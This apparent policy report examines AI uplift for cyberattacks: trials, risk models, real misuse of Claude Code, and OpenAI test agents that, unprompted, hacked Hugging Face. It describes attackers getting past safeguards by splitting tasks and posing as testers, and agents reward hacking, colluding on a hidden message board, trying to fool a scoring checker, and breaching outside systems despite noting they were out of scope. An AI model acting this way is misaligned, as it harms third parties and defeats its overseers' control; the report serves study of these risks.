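Measuring uplift requires comparing attackers who have AI with attackers who don't, which cyber range tests don't do. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that made this comparison, commissioned by AISI from the research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of smaller challenges. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half had none. The participants ranged from novices to technically skilled people, some with a background in security, but they were not expert hackers.

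AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed an attack. On the easiest attack chain, novices' completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and technical participants' rate was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who solved a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant.

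A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect. If half the participants were novices, each novice group would have had about 40 people, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been roughly 20 points either way. An 18-point gain would then be compatible with anything from no effect to a gain of nearly 40 points, so the non-significant result is inconclusive.

Within the chains, though, novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, which is different from making every step easier. Half of the people with AI also ran into refusals from the models' safeguards, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times.

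The earlier trial's results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and mostly failed, even with a chatbot. The researchers running the agent used simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a program froze.

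The contrast is striking, even though this follow-up had no control group and, in at least one case, a model saved time by building on what an earlier model had left on the target. The challenges were the same, so the main change was that an agent now did the work that people had previously had to do themselves on a chatbot's advice. Somebody who only restarts a frozen program is barely supervising the attack. As agents improve, some AI-assisted attacks by novices will therefore start to look like the unsupervised attacks that the state definition covers.

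For people with more skill, the evidence is mixed. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers and defenders both need this skill. AI roughly doubled the rate at which the 24 novices understood the software and brought them up to the level of the 24 experts, who gained almost nothing from it. According to EURECOM's account of the study, *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), experts often followed a false lead when a model confidently reported a flaw that didn't exist, and the time they lost outweighed the occasional gains elsewhere.

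A hacking competition produced the opposite result. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, but less skilled teams did worse with agents. Mitchell does not describe any random assignment, so stronger teams may have been more likely to bring an agent and to know how to use it. Beginners may also do better with a chatbot that explains things, while an agent that does the work may suit people who can tell when it has gone wrong. Sperisen and colleagues' result suggests that this advantage for experts disappears on tasks the agent can finish by itself.

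There appears to be no randomised study of skilled criminals or state hackers carrying out a whole attack, and such a study would be practically impossible for the most capable state groups. There also seems to be no randomised trial comparing people who use AI agents from 2026 with people who have no AI.

Uplift trials matter less under the state definition than under the European Code of Practice, which covers the lowering of barriers to entry for attackers. A developer could cite Aguirre and colleagues to argue that 2025 chatbots did not lower those barriers much, but it could not responsibly argue the same about agents released since, given how cheaply Claude Code solved the challenges that people had failed to solve.

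### Estimating uplift with a risk model

A trial can test only existing models and volunteer attackers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both limits by calculation. They described nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and estimated the yearly damage from each by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

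They then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had AI. For the probability of success, they defined the change as a ratio:

Efficacy uplift = expected probability of success with AI ÷ expected probability of success without AI

An efficacy uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference to an attempt's chance of success, and an uplift of 2 means the attempt is twice as likely to succeed. "Volume uplift", the growth in the number of attempts, was measured separately. The distinction is useful because an AI model could double the damage by making attacks either better or more numerous, and the two call for different defences.

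One of their examples is a ransomware gang that attacks small companies. The gang must succeed at every step of an attack, such as getting in, moving between machines and encrypting the data, so its overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Without AI, that probability is 6.4%. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each per year would succeed about 128 times and, at roughly $0.8 million per success, cause about $102 million in damage.

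Murray and colleagues also published estimates for each step with the best AI available in late 2025. Multiplying the most likely values gives a success rate of about 11%, so the efficacy uplift is about 1.7 and the same 2,000 attempts would succeed about 220 times. This is only an illustration, because Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values this way is statistically unsound. They instead drew many random values from each expert's range of estimates and compared the averages.

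Because the chances of success at each step multiply, modest help across many steps can matter. If AI improved the chance of success at each of nine steps by 6%, the overall chance would rise by nearly 70%. But a single difficult step can keep the overall chance low. If AI made every other step certain to succeed and that step still worked only one time in twenty, the attack would fail 95% of the time.

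With the AI of late 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and damage from email fraud by amateurs rose most. In these estimates, neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI, and no single quantity accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. Estimated damage rose again when Murray and colleagues assumed a much stronger AI that could solve every task in their two benchmark tests. For attacks on large infrastructure, it rose because such a model could probably help with sophisticated exploits, unlike the AI of 2025.

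In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to a quirk in how they collected the estimates, so it is weak evidence that AI tools of the time hindered skilled attackers.

The study's weak point is its inputs. Murray and colleagues approached 43 human experts, nine of whom supplied estimates for the ransomware example. For the other eight scenarios, they asked a language model to play five imaginary experts. On the ransomware example, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total damage than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

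The experts also had to guess, and their guesses couldn't be checked against data, because nobody has observed how a model's score on a hacking test translates into success against real companies. They disagreed most about the strongest models. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

Their assumption about current AI is also out of date. They assumed a model that solved 55% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. By June 2026, Mythos Preview had practically reached the maximum score, according to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). By that measure at least, the "much stronger AI" in their calculation now exists.

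The statutory harm threshold applies to a single incident, while the ransomware example adds up many losses of under a million dollars each, so the estimates can't be compared directly with the threshold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to estimate rare, extreme losses and that officials may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

A developer could adapt the method to produce that number. Suppose attackers make four attempts a year at an attack that would cause a billion-dollar loss, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 4%. If a model raised the chance per attempt to 3%, the yearly chance would be about 11%. Most people would call that increase material. These figures are invented, but if a developer wrote down even rough estimates, an outsider could see which assumption its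 conclusion depends on and challenge it.

### Why a test can mislead in both directions

The Last Ones is easier to attack than most real networks. It has no defenders watching for intruders, no software that blocks suspicious activity, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The range's builders also included a path to full control. A real network might have no complete path, or might have one that runs through a machine nobody has thought of.

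A model can make many failed attempts on the range before one succeeds, but a company with a competent security team might notice the first few and disconnect it. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks to which the attacker already has access, and said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It plans to build ranges with active defences.

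The tests also differ from ordinary use because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account would face more refusals than the testers did. But the tests without safeguards come closer to what he could do with a stolen copy or an open-weight model. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

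Other choices in test design make the risk look smaller than it is. AISI caps its short exercises at 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and connects the model to its tools with fairly simple software. It does this to keep results comparable over the years, and acknowledges that the cap lowers success rates. GPT-5.5 solved the last of the six long tasks on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. On the ranges, the limit is 100 million tokens, but models were still improving when they reached it, and a well-funded attacker could pay for more.

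Attackers also don't need to succeed reliably. A success rate of one in ten on a test network is low, but a criminal who tried the model once on each of 1,000 similar networks could expect about 100 successes. This holds only if the real networks are as weak as the test network and the failed attempts don't lead anyone to stop the attacks.

Test results also go out of date quickly. The newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the number of complete runs within weeks, though no new product had been released. A developer that tests once before release and then keeps improving its model may be relying on a result that no longer describes the model.

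Trials with people have similar problems. Volunteers have a few hours, while a criminal can practise for months. Volunteers in the RAND trial also had to work around refusals that an open-weight model might not have given them. On the other hand, their challenges had known solutions and carried no risk of arrest, which would make people bolder.

It is hard to say which errors are larger. Leaving defenders out of the test range does not much exaggerate a model's ability to attack a hospital with old software and nobody watching the network at night, but it probably makes the test a poor guide to attacks on a large bank. A developer that calls the risk immaterial because its tests were too easy on the model should be able to say which real networks it has in mind.

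### What defenders gain

None of these attack tests measures how much AI helps defenders. A model that makes attackers twice as capable could still make them no more successful if defenders improve as fast. In the ransomware example, AI raised the gang's success rate from 6.4% to about 11%, partly because the gang had about a 66% chance of getting in. If faster patching cut that chance to 39%, the overall success rate would fall back to 6.4%. Murray and colleagues left such defensive responses out of their calculation because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders.

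There is some evidence that defenders are finding many more flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

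Funding may explain as much of the increase as the new model does. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free model use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them at that scale. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than the AI tools they already used.

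Epoch AI found a clearer advance in writing exploits. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Better exploit writing also helps defenders, because a model that can test its own findings raises fewer false alarms, which saves a small team a lot of work.

Defenders can also use models on their own networks. AISI ran frontier models against its cloud systems for a limited time, found settings that weakened security and fixed them. The methods that took the most human effort produced the most useful results, so a hospital with two IT staff probably wouldn't benefit as much from asking a chatbot.

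Controlled evidence is scarcer on defence than on attack. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes one of the more relevant designs, which measures how well freelance developers who are not security specialists repair vulnerabilities with an AI model's help. The target is 60 developers, each working both with and without the model to reduce the effect of differences in skill.

Finding a software flaw protects users only once the fix is installed. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, and a model that writes exploits quickly gives them more time to use the flaw before everyone has updated. Epoch AI concluded that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. The recent surge in published flaws makes faster patching harder because staff have more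 fixes to install.

Defenders had hoped for a period in which only trusted organisations would have the strongest models. Axios reported that this head start was already shrinking when GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month. Open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, which gives a rough idea of how long organisations have to prepare before attackers can use similar abilities without safeguards.

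A developer assessing its model under the state definition can take better defences into account where they make a disaster less likely. But it can't offset the model's harms with its benefits, because the definition has no test for weighing them. A model might help a thousand companies fix their software and still create a foreseeable and material risk at hospitals that haven't fixed theirs.

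## How have people used AI in real attacks?

Since 2025, spies, criminals and a political activist have used AI models to break into real networks. In the best-documented cases, the model did most of the technical work, while people picked the victims and decided what to steal. The companies that investigated these attacks describe small groups working fast against many targets, but their accounts don't show how much of the groups' speed and reach was due to AI. None of the companies reports losses near the harm threshold in the state laws.

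### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. They targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins but did not name the victims.

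A human operator began each attack by entering a target. The group's own software then split the work into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing clients' defences. The coordination was new, but most of the programs that Claude ran were free tools that security testers use every day.

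People made a few important decisions. They approved the move from scanning to breaking in and the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and they decided which data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a victim's database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

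Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the "tactical" work, based on the operation's pace, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It didn't explain what it was counting. If it counted requests, a thousand automatic password tests would count for far more than one decision to attack a ministry.

The clearest gains were in speed and scale, since Claude handled several targets at once and made several requests per second at its peak. It is less clear that AI reduced the skill needed, because Anthropic described the group as well-resourced and professional, and its members had built the software that ran the agents. Claude also produced false results, including passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries. The operators had to check its output, which must have used up some of the time they saved.

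Some security specialists doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that these hackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which had wrongly put the attack's pace at thousands of requests per second.

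None of this suggests that Anthropic invented the campaign. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's 80–90% estimate or its attribution of the campaign to China, for which it published no evidence. Nobody has said publicly what the spies took.

### One criminal and 17 organisations

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and threatened to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal didn't encrypt anyone's systems, but demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, and occasionally more.

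Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped during live break-ins, and rewrote malware when antivirus software detected it. It then sorted the stolen records and used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. It also drafted ransom notes that gave victims two or three days to pay and warned them about regulations they might have broken.

The main change here was that the work needed fewer people. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what had once taken a team, and that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" (OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, quoting an interview with The Verge). But in its November report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic wrote that people had been "very much still in the loop" in the summer's operations. Both can be true, because Claude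 may have worked on every stage while a person directed it. A lawyer should be careful about relying on either phrase as evidence of autonomy.

Anthropic didn't report whether anyone paid. It is also unclear how skilled the criminal was beforehand, though they gave Claude a file of their preferred methods, which a complete beginner probably wouldn't have had.

### The cases of 2026

A year later, many more attackers were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with its stronger Mythos-class models.

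| Group | Who they were, according to Anthropic | Reported reach | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Spies linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations targeted | Chose each target and refined the agents' instructions |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Data from thousands of one software company's customers | Set general goals and ran the extortion |
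| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking spies, two of them students | About 50 organisations targeted | Built the tools and took part in some break-ins |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Set the scope for each target |
| GTG-50029 | A French-speaking political activist | At least 14 of 42 targets breached | Picked political targets and assigned the agents' tasks |

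The Russian group, GTG-20006, used AI agents to evade security products. These products recognise known malicious programs, so spies have to rebuild their tools after each detection. The agents monitored whether the group's programs had been detected, then altered and retested those that had until no product detected them. The group stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. It also attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described in July, so Anthropic isn't the only source of evidence for that method. Anthropic gave no figures for how long the group had needed to rebuild its tools without AI.

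One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected more than 2,100 tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. But ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and it is unclear how many of these companies it would have stolen from without AI.

The activist's case is better evidence of a change in skill. Working alone with stolen access to Claude, the activist developed an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw and built a search site for looking up people linked to a political movement. Anthropic took the case as a sign that AI is closing the gap between activists and state hackers. That may be right, though Anthropic didn't establish what the activist could have done without Claude.

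Some attackers used AI to look for new vulnerabilities. GTG-10007's agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case of an attacker having a zero-day exploit that the company believed AI had helped develop. The exploit got past the second login check in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it widely, but their implementation mistakes probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The tool's maker has since fixed the flaw, but Google couldn't say for certain that it had stopped the attack in time. The case suggests that AI can help a criminal obtain an exploit that would otherwise be expensive.

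Other investigators have studied files that attackers left behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a man who gave orders over Telegram to an AI agent running a DeepSeek model. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, said AI had dramatically increased the speed and scale of his campaigns. It also found signs that he had used OpenAI's Codex to develop exploits, but couldn't verify this because he had limited what his computer stored.

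The security company Hunt.io found similar material in folders that attackers had left open on the internet. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes an operation against government and financial systems in four countries. In *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, the company confirmed several break-ins, including one into a university's campus-card system. It also found that an agent had wrongly reported a success, and that the system kept assigning work based on that claim even though more than 27 follow-up tests failed.

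### The PHP vulnerabilities

In October 2026 governments in several countries took websites offline because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. The security firm Calif had found them in August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. The Google-owned firm Wiz found them independently a few weeks later, also using AI (Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026)). Both discoveries were defensive, and PHP's developers were preparing a fix in private.

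Word of the flaws got out on 20 October, when their reference numbers began to circulate and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. The first scanning tool named after the flaws appeared in Fastly's *PHP2Shell* records about eight hours after the video and ten hours before the official fix. By midday on 22 October, Fastly, which protects websites, had stored about 250,000 requests from such tools. About a third of the requests carried labels such as "authorized exposure check", so counting every request as an attack would exaggerate the threat.

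Attempts to exploit the flaws began on 17 October, three days before the leak, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). OpenAI said that AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker did (KSL, *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*). Both accounts can be true, because Calif made its discovery in August. The early attackers may have found the flaws independently, or somebody may have leaked the details earlier than anyone realised.

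For several days, no attempt to exploit PHP2Shell was confirmed to have succeeded. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none of the millions of attempts had worked. Two days later, attackers ran commands 35 times on three servers that the researcher Adel Karimi had set up to observe them. He had deliberately made those servers easy to attack, according to Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026). A second expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*.

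The security firm Dream then reported that Chinese hackers had used the flaws to take over 25 servers, some of them belonging to organisations affiliated with the US government. The hackers had Claude Code installed on their systems, along with an attack platform that used Chinese AI models, but Dream didn't think the attack was fully automated (TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026)). Nobody knows how much AI contributed to the attack.

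Some press coverage described the use of AI to find flaws as an AI-enabled attack. The Hindustan Times headline *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* attributed the use of AI to hackers, but the article described researchers using it to find the flaws. An attack on a PHP server isn't AI-enabled just because somebody used AI to discover the weakness. The case is good evidence that AI speeds up the search for serious flaws, but it offers little evidence about AI's usefulness to criminals.

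### Why threat reports are weak evidence of uplift

Threat reports describe real attacks, but investigators can't observe how the same attacker would have done without AI. The claim that attacking the 17 organisations would once have taken a team is therefore an expert's judgement. The RAND trial had a comparison group, but it did not involve real attackers.

The cases are also unrepresentative. Anthropic wrote that its 2026 examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. A larger dataset has a similar problem because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026)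 reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware and other attack tools. That figure excludes hackers who hid their purpose well or ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

The companies also have their own interests. A security firm can sell more protection if attackers look formidable. An AI developer may want credit for catching attackers, and Anthropic used its account of GTG-1002 to argue that defenders need Claude. But a developer also has good reasons to keep quiet about an attack that its safeguards missed. It is therefore hard to say whether the published cases make the problem look larger or smaller than it is.

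Attribution is also uncertain. Investigators infer who is behind an attack from language, choice of targets, working methods and mistakes, all of which a careful attacker can fake. Because of AI, Anthropic no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of a state operation. Attackers who use stolen access keys also make their activity look like that of the keys' owner.

An AI developer can read its model's output to a hacker in the logs, but that output may describe a break-in that never happened. Investigators who find an attacker's files can see the results but cannot always tell which tool produced them.

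Threat reports are much better at showing that an attack is possible than at predicting how many there will be. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can steal data from a real company in an afternoon. After GTG-1002, a developer could hardly claim that such attacks were unforeseeable, but it would need other evidence to estimate how many more attacks its model will lead to.

### Would the state definition cover these attacks?

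Both 2025 campaigns ended before California's act took effect in January 2026, but they are useful test cases for its cyber clause, which covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

GTG-1002's operators probably provided meaningful oversight. They spent little time on each approval, but they had Claude's findings in front of them, and each decision determined whether the attack continued. A judge who takes only ten minutes to approve a search warrant is still supervising the police. Anthropic called the human oversight "minimal", which doesn't mean that none of it was meaningful.

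The campaign as a whole looks like an AI-assisted attack, outside the clause, because the operators had already authorised the use of the stolen passwords, and a manager can supervise a job without watching every step. A lawyer could respond that, if each act counts separately, the part of the theft between approvals was unsupervised. In the database example, Claude created a hidden account and downloaded the data before the operator reviewed its work, and no person could have followed several requests per second.

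The result changes if only oversight by the developer or an honest user counts, because the spies' approvals would then be irrelevant. Anthropic's staff intervened by banning the accounts, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

The extortion campaign is harder to classify because less is known about how closely the criminal supervised Claude. Claude helped in real time during break-ins, which suggests somebody was at the keyboard. However, an illustrative session summary published by Anthropic indicates that the criminal had switched off confirmation prompts and wanted Claude to move on to the next victim after finishing each one. Any attack that ran unattended on those instructions might fall within the clause. Among the 2026 cases, GTG-50020 came closer because it used agents that tested and exploited live web applications without supervision. This still differs from an agent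 acting outside its instructions, because a criminal had chosen the target.

On the published facts, neither 2025 campaign came near the harm threshold. Anthropic reported no deaths, injuries or financial losses from GTG-1002, and the copied data might not count as property damage. If there were five break-ins and they formed a single incident, losses would have to average more than $200 million per break-in to cross the threshold.

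If all 17 organisations in the extortion campaign had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the limit. Even with the occasional higher demand, the criminal would have needed roughly 2,000 payments of that size, all from a single incident, to reach the limit.

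## What have AI agents done to real systems without being told to?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until a week after it had ended. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three other organisations. Nobody has reported damage near the harm threshold in the state laws. But those laws define a risk, so an incident that does little damage can still be evidence that a much worse one is foreseeable.

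### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied on isolated test environments to keep the agents off the internet.

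Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they trace the attack to exercises that have no solution. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing power to run for days, and many of the agents given impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another.

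The agents were not supposed to be in contact with each other. On 8 July some found they could leave messages in a shared service that supplied their software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Some assigned tasks to others, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone. A test that runs one agent at a time would not measure what agents can achieve as a group.

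Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper, which led them to expect a checker that would read each agent's record and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such checker, but the agents spent the next few days looking for a way to fool one, which led them to Hugging Face.

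### What the agents did at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and posted them on the message board. The next day agents got the company's servers to reveal internal files, and then to run commands the agents sent. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in a single process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

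The agents ran code in 41 of the processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys for its internal systems, and copied four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached a working product. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests, according to Hugging Face's later timeline of about 17,600 actions, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which also quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

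Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents used four accounts on outside services and took over a program that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal, which they used as a base for the attack. On 19 July, agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, setting off the alert that eventually led OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

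Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and brought in outside specialists. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, and it gave no figure for its losses. It had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. A hospital's security staff would face the same problem if developers made their models refuse more security requests.

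### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the models' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scoring, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The two motives are hard to separate, and the investigators had no time to check the classification closely.

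One agent noted in its written reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These notes contradict Forlini's claim that the models were not explicitly hacking Hugging Face and may not have considered the work cheating.

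A few agents held back. One declined to join because the activity was malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. The group also dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner through a hijacked account after one agent objected. The investigators' search found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

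OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. Developers train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and a model sometimes earns the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by testing how it responded to different inputs. The agent instead broke into where the program was stored, copied it and got full marks, so the training reinforced the break-in. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack. That model was an internal prototype, trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. It accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold publicly, accounted for about 5%.

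The agents' motives are less certain than the sequence of events. A model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also had about 1,300 very long records to get through, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. Hugging Face separately reconstructed much of the sequence of events by recovering agents' logs from the outside machine they had used as a base and matching them with its own platform's logs.

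### Other agents that went too far

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). All three involved an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and Defense One (2026) notes that each took a different approach to breaking in.

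Anthropic's models were supposed to be playing "capture the flag", a hacking game with practice targets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public library of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing*. Anthropic paused its hacking tests while it investigated.

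Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. That rate offers limited reassurance, because the first incidents happened in April and Anthropic found them only when it went looking in July. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions either. If neither the tester nor the victim notices a break-in, published incidents are a poor guide to how often break-ins happen.

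Britain's AISI also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 122 test runs on the live internet. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's much lower one, because an unsanctioned action can be far less serious than a break-in and a single run can contain several. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that the incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

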